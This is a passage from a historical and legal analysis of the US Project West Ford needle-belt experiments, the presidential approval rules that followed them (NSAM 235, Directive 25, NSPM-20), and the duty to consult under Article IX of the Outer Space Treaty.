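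The IAU met in Berkeley, California, a few days later. Some members were apparently hearing of West Ford for the first time, despite the reprints. The radio astronomers were the most hostile, mainly because they were not convinced that the belt would be temporary. On 24 August the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution that said "no group has the right" to change the Earth's environment significantly until the change has been thoroughly studied and agreed to internationally. The Assembly appealed to governments to consult the IAU before any space experiment that might affect astronomy, and not to proceed "until it is established beyond doubt that no damage will be done".

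The resolution combines several kinds of control. The word "agreement" suggests consent, although the astronomers didn't specify whose. In their appeal to governments, they asked only for consultation, but added a standard of proof that few experiments of any kind could meet. A second resolution, on West Ford itself, was more practical. According to Terrill, the astronomers thanked the United States for announcing its plans early and promising safeguards, but opposed the launch until someone showed that the belt would not last long. The radio astronomers had wanted this question settled in published papers, with time for others to study them.

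Goldberg wrote to Berkner again on 30 August. He pointed out that the Board had declared the test harmless without mentioning that this depended on the belt being short-lived, which in turn depended on its altitude. In September, a panel under the statistician John Tukey went further than the Board and advised the White House that the experiment would be safe for science even if the needles stayed up for very many years. Lincoln Laboratory's main paper on the needles' lifetime came out in *Science* on 6 October. The Air Force launched 15 days later, which left outside scientists little time to study it.

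### Three launches

The rocket launched on 21 October 1961 carried 350 million needles, weighing 28 kilograms, alongside a missile-warning satellite. The dispenser failed to spin up properly, and the needles came out in clumps. Later ground tests suggested that one reason was the packing method, which had let the needles touch before the naphthalene sealed them off. Bare metal surfaces that touch in a vacuum can weld together.

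The launch had another, less noticed fault. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2013) states that the package reached its intended orbit, but Wiedemann and colleagues calculate that it missed the self-cleaning band by about 500 kilometres. A control failure in the rocket had left the orbit roughly 170 kilometres too low and tilted at 96 degrees to the equator instead of about 90. Their account fits better with the plan in *Science*, which specified a polar orbit at 3,800 kilometres. In their simulations, even a single loose needle released there would still have been in orbit in August 1999. If the dispenser had worked, the United States would have created a belt lasting decades, which Findlay's committee had refused to accept that spring.

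The day after the launch, Alan McClure, an amateur astronomer, telegraphed Vice President Lyndon Johnson to protest. Johnson replied that outstanding scientists had examined the project and that the Space Science Board had found no adverse effects. He did not mention the Board's warning about later belts.

On 9 April 1962 the Air Force launched a much smaller payload of six copper dipoles, each large enough for radar to track. Lincoln Laboratory wanted to know whether needles would pick up an electric charge and slow down as they moved through the Earth's magnetosphere, which would bring them down sooner. The effect was insignificant. Taken literally, Kennedy's policy ruled out planning further launches of orbiting dipoles until scientists had analysed the main experiment. But six dipoles could hardly harm astronomical observations, and they helped answer the question that had worried astronomers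 most, which was how long the needles would stay in orbit.

After receiving a full account of the failed first attempt, the IAU's West Ford committee decided in May 1962 not to oppose another. The Space Science Board's study group, which by then included more astronomers, recommended that any new release take place at a height that guaranteed the needles a short time in orbit.

The Board told observatories on 3 May 1963 that a launch was near, and the public learned three days later. On 9 May a rocket carried up 480 million thinner needles, this time packed as five short discs, which would spin more steadily than one long cylinder. They entered an orbit about 3,600 kilometres high. The package separated some 20 minutes late, so sunlight struck it at the wrong angle and many needles stayed stuck together. Barentine puts the share that came loose at 15–40%, while NASA puts it at 25–45%. Enough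 came loose for the engineers to send messages in both directions using the needles on 15 May.

By mid-June the needles formed a closed ring about 63,000 kilometres around, with a cross-section of 15 by 30 kilometres. Each cubic kilometre held between three and nine needles, so a needle's nearest neighbour was typically about 300 metres away.

### Brightness and lifetime

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
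| Needles released | 480 million | Between about 70 and 215 million |
| Brightness | 1–2% of the natural night sky | 1.6% a week after release; no more than about 0.8% by 30 May |
| Radio astronomy | Severe interference unlikely with small telescopes and existing receivers | Findlay's searches in May–June and October found no signal |
| Re-entry of the average needle | 1 January 1966 | Over several months around that date |
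| Lasting debris | None expected from loose needles | 46 tracked clumps still in orbit in 2013 |

Władysław Turski, a Polish astronomer, estimated that the belt would be 1% as bright as the sky, and Donald Blackwell and Robert Wilson in Britain estimated 2%. All three assumed that all the needles would spread out. If fewer than half did, the belt should have been well under 1% as bright as the sky, which is consistent with the observers' failure to see it at the end of May. One group claimed to detect it at 0.5%, but Irwin Shapiro of Lincoln Laboratory and his colleagues replied that no needles had been in that part of the sky. The observations therefore rule out a belt much brighter than predicted, but they test the forecasts only loosely.

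Physics Today's *Project West Ford* (1964) reports the Space Science Board's conclusion that the belt had not interfered with optical or radio astronomy. Findlay's committee limited its own finding to the observing techniques of the day. It had good reason to, because a signal that looked negligible in 1961 could become one of the most important in astronomy within a few years. Turski had estimated that a belt might brighten the radio sky by the equivalent of about 5 kelvins. In 1964 two radio astronomers detected a faint glow of about 3 kelvins from every direction, which turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. They worked at a lower frequency than the one the needles reflected best, and Findlay's searches suggest that Turski's figure was far too high for the real belt.

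Shapiro's account of the needles' return closely matched his prediction. He calculated that most of them had floated down unharmed, leaving about five per square kilometre in the polar regions. Clumps of needles stay in orbit longer because they have less surface for their weight, so sunlight moves them less. Wiedemann and colleagues estimate that the 1961 failure left about 40,000 small clusters, containing 750,000 needles but weighing just 60 grams in total, and that most will stay up for a long time. The 1963 launch left about 1,000 clusters, of which 212 remained in 1999 according to their simulation. KeepTrack's *WESTFORD NEEDLES (02364)* gives July 2026 orbital data for one of these clusters.

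The clusters are a tiny part of the debris at that height, but they reveal a gap in the review, which had concentrated on how a properly released belt would behave. Turski had warned in 1962 that a partial success could have completely unpredictable effects.

### Whether to oppose a harmless first test

An astronomer could believe that the first belt was harmless and still want to stop it. Findlay later wrote that astronomers could either oppose the test at once, because military planners might find a working system too useful to give up, or let it go ahead and measure its effects. The second opinion prevailed, he wrote, "but only as a majority view". Scientific American's *A Fight for the Purity of the Night Sky* likewise describes critics who worried less about the test than about what might come after it.

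Sandage, who was on Findlay's committee, measured the belt with Charles Kowal at Palomar. They judged it harmless to ground-based astronomy. But they calculated that a belt with 100 times the payload would at first be four times as bright as the natural night sky, and warned against accepting "the principle of unilateral contamination". Their calculation was pessimistic because it used their upper limit for the belt's brightness, about 4% of the sky's. Based on the 1.6% measured on 18 May, the larger belt would be 1.6 times as bright as the sky, which would still ruin observations of faint objects.

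The payload they imagined was plausible. By 1965 Lincoln Laboratory had studied an operational belt of 800 kilograms. The 1963 needles together weighed about 19 kilograms, and fewer than half of them spread out, so the operational belt would have contained at least 90 times as much dispersed copper. It would have orbited much higher, which makes a direct comparison of brightness unreliable, but it would have stayed up indefinitely. The Defense Science Board found it "difficult to imagine" that such a belt would not seriously endanger more than one branch of science.

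Lovell's objection did not depend on any of these numbers. In May 1963, with the belt already in orbit, he said the damage lay not in this experiment alone but in "the attitude of mind which makes it possible without international agreement and safeguards". By that standard, even an accurate forecast of no harm would not have justified the launch, because the Americans had judged the forecast themselves.

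Edward Purcell, a Harvard physicist who advised the White House, had defended the belt in *New Scientist* in 1962. He argued that if no weighing of risks can ever justify an irreversible act, responsible people cannot act at all, while irresponsible people carry on unchecked. The American government, he said, had a valid purpose and had given the world's scientists a year to examine its plan. Purcell thought this precedent might matter more than the belt itself. Findlay agreed afterwards that the decision had been "responsible and rational".

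Purcell's argument is strong against the IAU's demand for proof beyond doubt, which would have blocked good experiments along with bad ones. It is weaker against Lovell, who wanted other countries to take part in weighing the risks and benefits. The openness that Purcell praised was also incomplete, since Liller had been unable to check the most important figures.

Running a small test first makes sense if its effects are temporary and someone can still refuse the larger version. The belt's effects would be temporary only if the rocket reached the right orbit, and in 1961 it did not. The ability to refuse the larger version depended on Kennedy's policy, which he or a later president could have withdrawn.

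### What the review changed

The astronomers made West Ford safer and much more public. In the spring of 1961 they kept the needles out of an orbit where they would have stayed for 20 years. The needles released in 1963 went into an orbit from which sunlight cleared the loose ones within about three years. The astronomers also obtained a worldwide observing campaign and a presidential promise about later belts. They might have had no such influence. Joseph Turner, an editor at *Science*, pointed out in September 1961 that if the government had run the experiment in secret, probably nobody would have noticed the belt.

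The scientists did not gain a veto, and the government said so. In March 1962 the American delegation brought a position paper on West Ford to the United Nations committee on outer space. In the paper, which Barentine quotes, the United States refused to accept that it needed "consultation with and approval by other countries" before acting in space. It argued that such a commitment would place "presently unacceptable limits on our freedom of action". The delegation also noted that no foreign government had officially complained. The objections had come from astronomers and their societies, and Washington was willing to listen to them but did not have to do what they asked.

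Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, later promised that the United States would consult scientists before any similar activity. Terrill found no discussion of international law in the Air Force's plans for West Ford, but the dispute helped lead to a duty to consult in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

The operational belt was abandoned for military reasons. In 1965 a Defense Science Board panel of three, including Goldberg, compared it with ordinary communication satellites. The belt would carry about 600 bits a second on a channel, and a satellite about 80,000. For the price of the belt, the Pentagon could double the number of satellites it planned to launch. The panel recommended dropping the idea on grounds of military cost and performance alone, and put its warning about the harm to science in an appendix. The astronomers' demands may still have had a small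 influence through the price, since the panel estimated that a belt with a limited life would cost as much as two extra rocket launches. But Kennedy's safeguards were never tested against a belt that the military badly wanted.

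## Approval by the head of state: the American rule since 1963

On 17 April 1963, three weeks before the second load of West Ford needles went into orbit, President Kennedy reserved the decision on such experiments for himself. He had personally approved Starfish Prime the year before. His confidential order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963), went to nine heads of departments and agencies and to his advisers on science and national security. It also required anyone in the government who proposed such an experiment to report its possible side effects.

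### Memorandum 235

The order covered any large scientific or technological experiment that might have "significant or protracted effects" on living things or their physical surroundings. It also covered any experiment that could lead to "domestic or foreign allegations" of such effects, even if the sponsoring agency was confident that the allegations would prove unfounded.

Kennedy's rule covered alleged effects as well as those the sponsor forecast, so it would have applied to West Ford and Starfish Prime, which both drew protests well before launch. If only the sponsor's forecast had counted, both could have escaped review. A protest shows that someone outside the project expects a worse outcome, which an over-optimistic sponsor needs to know. The rule still relied on agencies to report their own experiments, and the planners of a secret experiment like Argus would have had to imagine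 the objections.

The head of the sponsoring agency had to notify the president's science adviser early enough for the government to modify, postpone or cancel the experiment. The agency also had to write a detailed evaluation of the experiment's importance and possible direct and indirect effects. The science adviser checked that the sponsor had properly weighed the need against the possible harm, and recommended a course of action to the president. If the information was inadequate, the adviser could ask the sponsor for more studies or conduct an independent one. No experiment that might have significant or protracted adverse effects could go ahead without the president's prior approval.

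This review was stronger than the one astronomers had managed for West Ford, because a White House official could demand data that the Air Force had kept from outsiders. But the reviewer worked for the president, who would make the decision and might want the experiment for other reasons.

For experiments with major national security implications, the sponsor also had to notify the national security adviser, who chose the review procedure case by case. The memorandum's example was atmospheric nuclear tests. Another test like Starfish Prime would therefore have had no fixed review procedure, though it would still have needed the president's approval.

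Kennedy's rule required agencies to explain an experiment to the public early and widely, but only after its approval and as far as security allowed. If an experiment might do harm beyond the United States, the National Academy of Sciences and international bodies "may be consulted". The science adviser would recommend whether to do so, in consultation with the State Department and the experiment's sponsor. The final decision had to "continue to reside with the government". The rule kept to the position American diplomats had taken at the United Nations a year earlier, that the United States needed no other country's approval.

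Moving the decision to the president changes whose losses count. A president answers for the whole country, so damage to one agency's satellites counts even if another agency wants the test. Harm to other countries still doesn't count, because the president doesn't answer to them.

### Memorandum 269 and nuclear tests

The test ban treaty of 1963 allowed underground explosions only if their radioactive debris stayed inside the testing country's borders. On 31 October, three weeks after the treaty took effect, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy issued a separate procedure. The JFK Library's archive record of it, *NSAM 269, Procedure for Approval of Certain Nuclear Tests*, shows that it went to the secretaries of state and defence and five other senior officials.

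Whether a test needed review again depended on what others might allege. In *Procedures for Approval of Certain Nuclear Tests*, Kirkpatrick (1963), the CIA's executive director, told colleagues that a committee would review any American test that "might give rise to a claimed violation" of the treaty. Sponsors had to study where the debris would go, what people would see, what publicity to expect and whether foreign countries could detect the test. Kirkpatrick assigned one CIA office to analyse how foreigners would react. Other countries thus influenced the decision only through American predictions of their complaints. The study of detection could also help sponsors avoid a claim as well as predict one, since a test that nobody abroad could detect would provoke none.

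In June 1964 President Johnson gave the job of reviewing underground nuclear tests to a committee under the national security adviser. According to the White House's *Review of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1964), the committee examined each year's test programme and each quarter's requests for individual tests. Its advice had to reach the president in time for "full consideration". The arms control agency, the science adviser and the budget director had seats on the committee, so officials with no stake in a test could question it.

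President Nixon's White House continued to handle such cases. In *Cape Keraudren Nuclear Excavation Project and the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, Kissinger (1969) ordered a similar group of agencies to study whether a plan to excavate with nuclear explosives in Australia was compatible with the treaty. Two years later, according to *Time*, Nixon himself approved Cannikin, an underground test in Alaska of a warhead for the Spartan anti-missile system.

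### Presidential Directive 25

On 14 December 1977 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, issued Presidential Directive 25 to replace Memorandum 235. The directive kept the 1963 structure but changed who reviews an experiment and which experiments must go to the president. *Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise* (Buenconsejo, Lal and colleagues, 2019) reprints the directive in full.

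| | Memorandum 235 (1963) | Directive 25 (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that trigger review | "Significant or protracted", on the environment | "Major and protracted", on the environment or other public or private interests |
| Allegations that trigger review | Any that could result | Any that one could reasonably expect |
| Reviewer | President's science adviser | Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), consulting the chair of the Council on Environmental Quality |
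| President must approve | Possible "significant or protracted" adverse effects | Possible "particularly serious or protracted" adverse effects |
| Agency head may approve | No provision | Possible "serious or protracted" adverse effects |
| Effects abroad | Government may consult scientific and international bodies | The same, and the secretary of state must receive notice |

The directive's approval thresholds are carelessly worded. A protracted effect, such as the radiation belt from Starfish Prime, meets both the president's threshold and the agency head's, which leaves room for argument about who must approve an experiment with mild but lasting effects.

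The directive's ninth paragraph also set a separate procedure for nuclear-powered spacecraft. Some spacecraft carry a generator that makes electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium-238. If a launch fails, the plutonium may come down anywhere along the flight path. In 1964 an American navigation satellite failed to reach orbit and its generator burned up as designed, releasing about 20,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of plutonium-238 into the atmosphere. Engineers then redesigned the generators to survive re-entry, and the new ones stayed intact in accidents in 1968 and 1970.

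Under the ninth paragraph, a launch with more than 20 curies of the most toxic materials needed the president's approval, which the director of OSTP could give on his behalf. A panel from NASA and the departments of defence and energy evaluated the risks first. Four months after the directive came out, Minogue (1978), in *Recommended Agency Plan for Nuclear Safety Evaluations of Future Space Programs*, criticized this arrangement because some panel members had a direct interest in developing or using the systems they reviewed. Minogue, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, advised his agency to stay off the panel and send an observer who would report separately to OSTP.

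The government amended the directive on 17 May 1995 and 8 May 1996. The text of the amendments does not appear to be public, but they probably added the Environmental Protection Agency to the panel and made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its technical adviser, since both agencies had those roles by 2019.

The documented uses of Directive 25 all seem to involve launches of nuclear material. In 2006, for example, the director of OSTP cited it in approving New Horizons, the probe to Pluto. The directive's general rule for other kinds of experiments may therefore have gone unused for decades.

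By 2019 the White House had never refused a launch. The review may still have been useful, because Buenconsejo and colleagues found that the risk analyses could lead engineers to change a spacecraft, its rocket or its route. They were less impressed by OSTP's role at the end. The whole process took six and a half years on average and cost at least $32 million, but OSTP had little time to read the results and added no analysis of its own. It decided no more than three months before launch, when a refusal would have wasted years of work, a problem Kennedy had tried to avoid by asking for early notice.

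### Three tiers for nuclear launches

*Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (NSPM-20), President Trump's 2019 memorandum, replaced only the ninth paragraph of Directive 25. Under the old rules, even a small plutonium heater needed White House approval. The memorandum let the head of the sponsoring agency approve most launches and, for the first time, tied the level of approval to the estimated chance of a serious accident.

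NSPM-20 measures radiation doses in rem. Buenconsejo and colleagues put the average American's exposure from natural and human sources at 0.36 rem a year, so 25 rem is about 70 years of such exposure. The memorandum sets safety guidelines for accidents and also sets much lower probabilities at which a launch moves to a higher tier.

| Dose to any member of the public | Guideline: chance should not exceed | Chance that moves a launch up |
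|---|---|---|
| 25 millirem to 5 rem | 1 in 100 | None |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000, to Tier II |
| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000, to Tier III |

The tiers also depend on what the spacecraft carries. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives each radioactive substance a reference quantity, called its A2 value, for use in transport rules.

- **Tier I** covers sources of up to 100,000 times the A2 value. The head of the sponsoring agency authorizes the launch.
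- **Tier II** covers larger sources, reactors that run on low-enriched uranium, and small sources with a high enough chance of a 5 to 25 rem exposure. The agency head still decides, but must first consider a review by a board drawn from several agencies.
- **Tier III** covers any launch with a high enough chance of an exposure above 25 rem, and reactors that use any other nuclear fuel, because of concerns about the spread of nuclear weapons. After the board's review, the president must authorize the launch. The director of OSTP may do so instead, unless the sponsor is the defence department or an intelligence agency.

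Using the A2 values that Buenconsejo and colleagues used, we find that a heater with two grams of plutonium fuel contains 6,840 times A2, and the generator on a Mars rover contains 13 million times A2. Based on quantity alone, the heater belongs in Tier I and the generator in Tier II.

Suppose NASA plans a probe with a 2-in-a-million chance of exposing someone to more than 25 rem. Any chance above one in a million puts a launch in Tier III, however little material it carries, so NASA's administrator must obtain the board's review and then ask OSTP for authorization. The probe's risk is only a fifth of the 1 in 100,000 that the safety guideline permits, so the president's office reviews even launches that the guidelines treat as acceptable.

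A second NASA spacecraft carries a source below 100,000 times A2 and has a 3-in-a-million chance of exposing someone to between 5 and 25 rem. That risk is about a thirtieth of the guideline for that dose. The quantity alone would put the launch in Tier I, but the probability moves it to Tier II, as long as the chance of a dose above 25 rem stays below one in a million. NASA's administrator can authorize this launch after the board's review, without asking the White House.

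These results depend on estimates the sponsor must produce. If the true risk of the first launch were ten times lower, at 1 in 5 million, the launch would not need the president's approval. If it were ten times higher, at 1 in 50,000, the launch would break the safety guideline. Errors of that size are plausible for rare accidents, and in 1962 physicists' estimates of how many electrons a bomb could trap differed by more than a factor of ten. The board looks for gaps in the sponsor's analysis but is not responsible for repeating it. It does not have to see Tier I launches, so if the second spacecraft's analysts had put the risk at 0.9 in a million, the board might never have checked their figure.

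The tiers also don't depend on how many people an accident would harm. A launch that might give one person 30 rem and a launch that might give 10,000 people the same dose fall in the same tier if the accidents are equally likely. The safety report must estimate how many people might receive more than 5 rem, so the official who decides will see the difference, but the estimate doesn't affect which official decides.

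Both Directive 25 and NSPM-20 still appeared to be in force in April 2026, when the White House (2026) set out a programme to build nuclear reactors for space. NASA is to have one ready for launch to the Moon by 2030, and the Pentagon is to deploy another in space by 2031. Under the plan, agencies must look for "efficiencies" in safety analysis and launch approval, and OSTP had 90 days to list the obstacles. OSTP coordinates the programme, and the OSTP director can also authorize NASA's Tier III launches, so the same office promotes the reactors and may have to judge their risks. The agencies building the reactors can authorize the launches themselves if the reactors run on low-enriched uranium and stay below the Tier III risk level.

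### Whom the rule binds

The American rule is an instruction from a president to federal agencies. Directive 25 requires an environmental impact statement for major experiments that agencies fund or license, so it does not cover a private experiment with neither federal money nor a federal licence. Even a company that launches nuclear material does not need the president's approval, because under NSPM-20 the secretary of transportation licenses commercial launches in all three tiers.

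Outsiders cannot enforce the rule in court either, because NSPM-20 expressly creates no rights against the government. Opponents of three nuclear-powered NASA missions did sue, but over the environmental impact statements that Congress had required. One of these missions was the Saturn probe Cassini, which carried 33 kilograms of plutonium-238. The suit failed to stop its launch in 1997 (Ambrose 2019, *White House Overhauls Launch Approval Process for Nuclear Spacecraft*).

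Under Directive 25, security cases remain separate, and the national security adviser chooses the procedure for each one, as in 1963. Under NSPM-20, the head of a sponsoring agency can, after consulting that adviser, exclude members of the review board from a particular review, so the experiments most likely to be secret can also have the fewest reviewers.

People in other countries have no vote, although a failed launch could drop plutonium on them. The State Department now has a seat on the review board and can raise their concerns, but it represents American interests. Directive 25 still allows, but does not require, the government to consult international bodies about an experiment that might cause harm abroad.

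## The duty to consult other states

Since 1967, Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty has required a government to consult other states before it carries out an experiment in space that it has reason to believe would interfere with their peaceful use of space. Directive 25 leaves such consultation optional. The treaty does not require the talks to end in agreement, although the Soviet Union had originally proposed that requirement.

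### A committee of scientists

Scientists set up the first international body for judging such experiments in advance. In 1961 the International Council of Scientific Unions declared that countries planning space experiments that might harm other research should provide the information needed to evaluate them, according to the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017). The council's Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) was responsible for the evaluation, and on 9 May 1962 it voted in Washington to create a Consultative Group on Potentially Harmful Effects of Space Experiments.

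*Scientists Set Up 'Watchdog' Group* (N.Z. Press Association, 1962) reports that the group was to send its recommendations for or against an experiment to scientific organisations and to "appropriate bodies of the United Nations". The vote responded to proposals made in 1961, so it was not a protest against Starfish Prime, which was still two months away. West Ford was a likelier first case. *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities* (Listner, 2022) reports that the group demanded that the United States consult it before launching more needles. That demand and pressure from Soviet diplomats led the United States to promise to consult before similar experiments.

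The group could recommend but could not forbid, and its influence was clearest where the countries with rockets already shared its aim. COSPAR papers show that in 1964 American, Soviet and European specialists were working out how to keep microbes from Earth off Mars. They proposed keeping the chance of a single live organism aboard a landing craft below 1 in 10,000, and the group asked launching countries to plan only fly-by missions for the time being. A country that contaminated Mars would bear much of the harm itself, because it would spoil its own search for life there, while the sponsor of a needle belt lost far less if the belt harmed foreign astronomers' work.

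In 1964 the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space urged states planning experiments to ask the group for a scientific analysis. Moro-Aguilar (2022) writes in *Mega-Constellations of Satellites and their Impact on Astronomy* that this advice did not replace the separate duty of governments to consult each other, which the UN had declared a few months earlier.

### From agreement to consultation

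In March 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy about what he called "heavenly matters". He suggested that any experiment that might hinder other countries' exploration of space should first be discussed and agreed internationally (Sterns and Tennen, 2010, *Consideration of 'Heavenly Matters' and the Evolution of Article IX*). That year a Soviet draft declaration turned the suggestion into a general rule that states could take such measures only after "prior discussion of and agreement upon" them by the countries concerned. Langston and Gabrynowicz, in *A Chronological Survey of the Development of Art. IX*, trace Article IX of the later treaty back to this sentence in the draft.

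The Soviet rule would have let any country concerned stop an experiment by refusing consent. The draft didn't explain how to tell which countries were concerned, and a radiation belt concerns every country with a satellite. The Soviet Union went against its own proposal that autumn by setting off three nuclear explosions in space without anyone's agreement, then submitted the same rule to the UN again in April 1963.

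Christol's *The International Law of Outer Space* reprints the rival drafts. In its draft of December 1962, Britain asked states to have due regard to one another's interests and to the need for consultation. An American draft four days later contained neither idea. According to the United Nations record of one debate, a delegate who preferred the Soviet proposals concluded that Washington wanted to avoid binding agreements that might hamper its military research. The delegate was hostile, but the conclusion fits the American position paper of March 1962, in which Washington had rejected any need for other countries to approve West Ford.

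The Soviet Union complained to the UN about "Dangerous United States Activities in Outer Space" in a letter of 24 May 1963, two weeks after the second belt of West Ford needles went up. It objected that the United States had not consulted the world's scientists about the project, and also raised the Argus explosions. The United States replied that it had published scientific information in advance and that the Soviet Union had also tested nuclear weapons at high altitude. By 29 May the two sides had agreed on a recommendation that described preventing harmful interference as urgent. Moro-Aguilar notes that the Soviet Union read even this as support for prior agreement.

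*The Legal Regime of Outer Space*, a resolution by the international lawyers of the Institut de Droit International, offered a broader formula in September 1963. It covered experiments that might modify the environment of the Earth, other celestial bodies or space to the detriment of science, human well-being or another state, and declared that they "necessarily affect directly the interests of the whole international community". The resolution called for international arrangements to guard against the risk but proposed no procedure, so it left open whether the international community should be informed, heard or asked for permission.

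The UN settled on a duty to consult, set out in Principle 6 of the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States*, which the General Assembly passed without a vote on 13 December 1963. Principle 6 protected other states' activities in space but left out the Earth's environment, which the Institut had put first. Canada's delegates noticed the gap but said they were confident that a state planning an experiment harmful to the Earth's environment "would spontaneously undertake consultation".

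| Text | Experiments covered | What the sponsor must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet drafts, 1962 and 1963 | Any that might hinder other countries' peaceful use of space | Discuss the experiment and obtain agreement |
| British draft, December 1962 | No special category | Have due regard to the need for consultation in all space activities |
| American draft, December 1962 | None | Nothing |
| Institut resolution, September 1963 | Any that might harmfully modify the environment of Earth or space | Left to future arrangements |
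| Principle 6, December 1963 | Any that would cause potentially harmful interference with other states' peaceful use of space | Consult |
| Article IX, 1967 | The same, but protecting only parties to the treaty | Consult |

A General Assembly declaration doesn't bind states as a treaty does. When governments negotiated the treaty in Geneva in 1966, the Soviet draft repeated Principle 6, and the American draft again had no duty to consult. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, accepted the Soviet text. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Sixty-Eighth Meeting* (1966) shows that he also warned against procedures so rigid that they might hinder research.

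Japan wanted a state planning a potentially harmful experiment to notify the UN secretary-general as well. The Soviet delegate, Morozov, answered that warnings would travel faster directly between governments. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967), by the NASA lawyers Dembling and Arons, suggests a more important reason was that Moscow wanted the secretary-general to have no role in applying the treaty. Japan then offered to let states choose between the two routes, but the Soviet Union refused that too. As a result, no central register shows whether a government has consulted anyone.

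### What Article IX requires

The Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs' *International Space Law* (2025), took effect in October 1967. It requires a state to consult if it "has reason to believe" that an activity it or its nationals plan in space "would cause potentially harmful interference" with other parties' peaceful activities there. A party that has reason to believe someone else's experiment would cause such interference "may request consultation". The duty extends to private experiments because it covers activities planned by nationals, and because Article VI makes governments authorize and supervise what their companies do in space.

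The state planning the experiment is the first to judge whether it has reason to believe that interference would follow. Moro-Aguilar points out that a government licensing a large group of satellites could easily decide that it has none. The treaty's wording also allows a stricter reading, in which published calculations can give a government reason to expect interference even when it would prefer not to. By that standard, the Argus results gave the United States reason to expect a strong radiation belt from Starfish Prime. But the treaty provides no court or committee to apply the stricter reading, so in practice the planning state's judgment stands unless another state challenges it.

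Lawyers also disagree about how serious the expected interference must be. Listner reads "potentially" to mean that any imaginable interference would trigger the duty. Almost every launch would then require consultation, which he calls "arbitrary and unrealistic in practice". The grammar supports a narrower reading, in which the state must have reason to believe that interference *would* occur, and only its harmfulness may be uncertain. A planned debris cloud in a busy orbit would meet that test, but an ordinary satellite with a remote chance of hitting something would not.

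The interference must also affect the "peaceful exploration and use of outer space". If the treaty had been in force in 1962, Britain could have invoked it on behalf of its satellite Ariel, but not over the fears of blindness and fallout that members of Parliament raised. Whether Article IX protects astronomy from the ground is disputed, because on a strict reading a telescope in Chile is not an activity in space. Moro-Aguilar argues that the article must protect astronomers because it grew out of West Ford, which was expected to harm observatories on the ground. He also cites Goldberg, who told the General Assembly in 1966 that Article IX and two other articles would protect even states without space programmes from "disturbances". The history is persuasive, but no court has ruled on the point.

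The treaty does not define "appropriate international consultations". It sets no minimum period, lists no required documents and has no rule about whom to invite. Morozov told the other negotiators that consultation obviously required advance notice and that information about harmful effects must be compulsory. Moro-Aguilar thinks affected states should at least learn enough to protect their own activities. A public announcement like the one before Starfish Prime would not be enough, because the state making it does not ask others for their views.

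In Geneva, the Lebanese delegate pointed out another weakness. The draft let a state request consultation but did not expressly require the other state to accept. Morozov replied that the treaty would be binding, so a state would have to comply. The negotiators left the wording unchanged. The treaty also does not require a state to suspend an experiment while a request is pending, so a government could technically accept a meeting and launch before it took place, though that would be hard to justify as good faith.

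The article prescribes no outcome because the two space powers could agree only on a duty to consult. The Soviet Union gave up the word "agreement", and the United States accepted a duty it had left out of its own drafts. Dembling and Arons called the consultation mandatory and treated it as the way to enforce the article's wider duty of due regard. This enforcement is weak because a sponsor may still go ahead after listening to every objection, and only governments can object. Under this rule, the astronomers who opposed West Ford would have needed a foreign ministry to object for them.

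### The record since 1967

Listner and Moro-Aguilar, both writing in 2022, found no formal consultation under Article IX and no formal request for one, and none appears to have become public since. Several countries have deliberately destroyed satellites in orbit while Article IX has been in force.

China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile on 11 January 2007, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Some are still in orbit and endanger other countries' satellites, which makes the test one of the clearest cases for consultation. China later claimed to have alerted the United States, Japan and others beforehand. Listner observes that even if it had, it never formally invoked Article IX.

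After the explosion, Japan asked China to confirm the test. Some have treated this as a request for consultation, but Article IX refers to a "planned" activity. Listner adds that Western intelligence agencies probably knew a test was coming, yet no government asked for talks in time.

A year later, in February 2008, the United States announced that it would shoot down USA-193, a failed spy satellite that was about to fall to Earth, and did so within a week. Despite the announcement, no state requested consultation under the article. India gave no formal notice under the article before its anti-satellite test in March 2019, and neither did Russia before it destroyed the satellite Cosmos 1408 in November 2021. Debris from the Russian test forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter.

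In December 2021 China complained to the UN secretary-general that Starlink satellites from the American company SpaceX had twice come dangerously close to its space station. It cited Article V, which requires states to report phenomena in space that could endanger astronauts. The United States answered that neither approach had met its criteria for an emergency warning. Article V suited a complaint about past danger to astronauts, but SpaceX planned to launch thousands more satellites, and China could have requested consultation about those under Article IX. Listner suspects that China chose Article V instead of Article IX to avoid setting a precedent.

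#### Whether secrecy explains the silence

Listner's explanation is that both consulting and asking to consult reveal secrets. A government that consults about its own weapon test tells rivals what it is testing, while one that requests consultation shows that it knows about another state's test, and perhaps how it found out. The United States, for example, might have revealed an intelligence source if it had confronted China in 2006. States also fear that answering requests would set a precedent, allowing rivals to demand talks about every secret launch.

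Listner goes further and suggests that this silence may have created a legal exemption for national security. A practice becomes customary international law if states follow it consistently and because they believe the law requires or permits it. Listner thinks the practice is "probably" consistent enough. His evidence that states hold this belief is largely a 2021 interview in which Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, said that Russia had no duty to warn anybody about anti-satellite tests. Listner acknowledges that Dvorkin may not have been speaking for his government, and calls the exemption "notional for the time being".

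American conduct in 2008 counts against an exemption for military operations. When officials announced the plan to destroy the satellite USA-193, James Jeffrey, the deputy national security adviser, told reporters that the government did not believe the operation met Article IX's standard for consultation but would keep other countries informed anyway. He could have said that military operations were exempt, but he treated the article as applicable and argued that this operation fell below its threshold. The United States also chose to strike at a low altitude, where most of the debris fell out of orbit within weeks.

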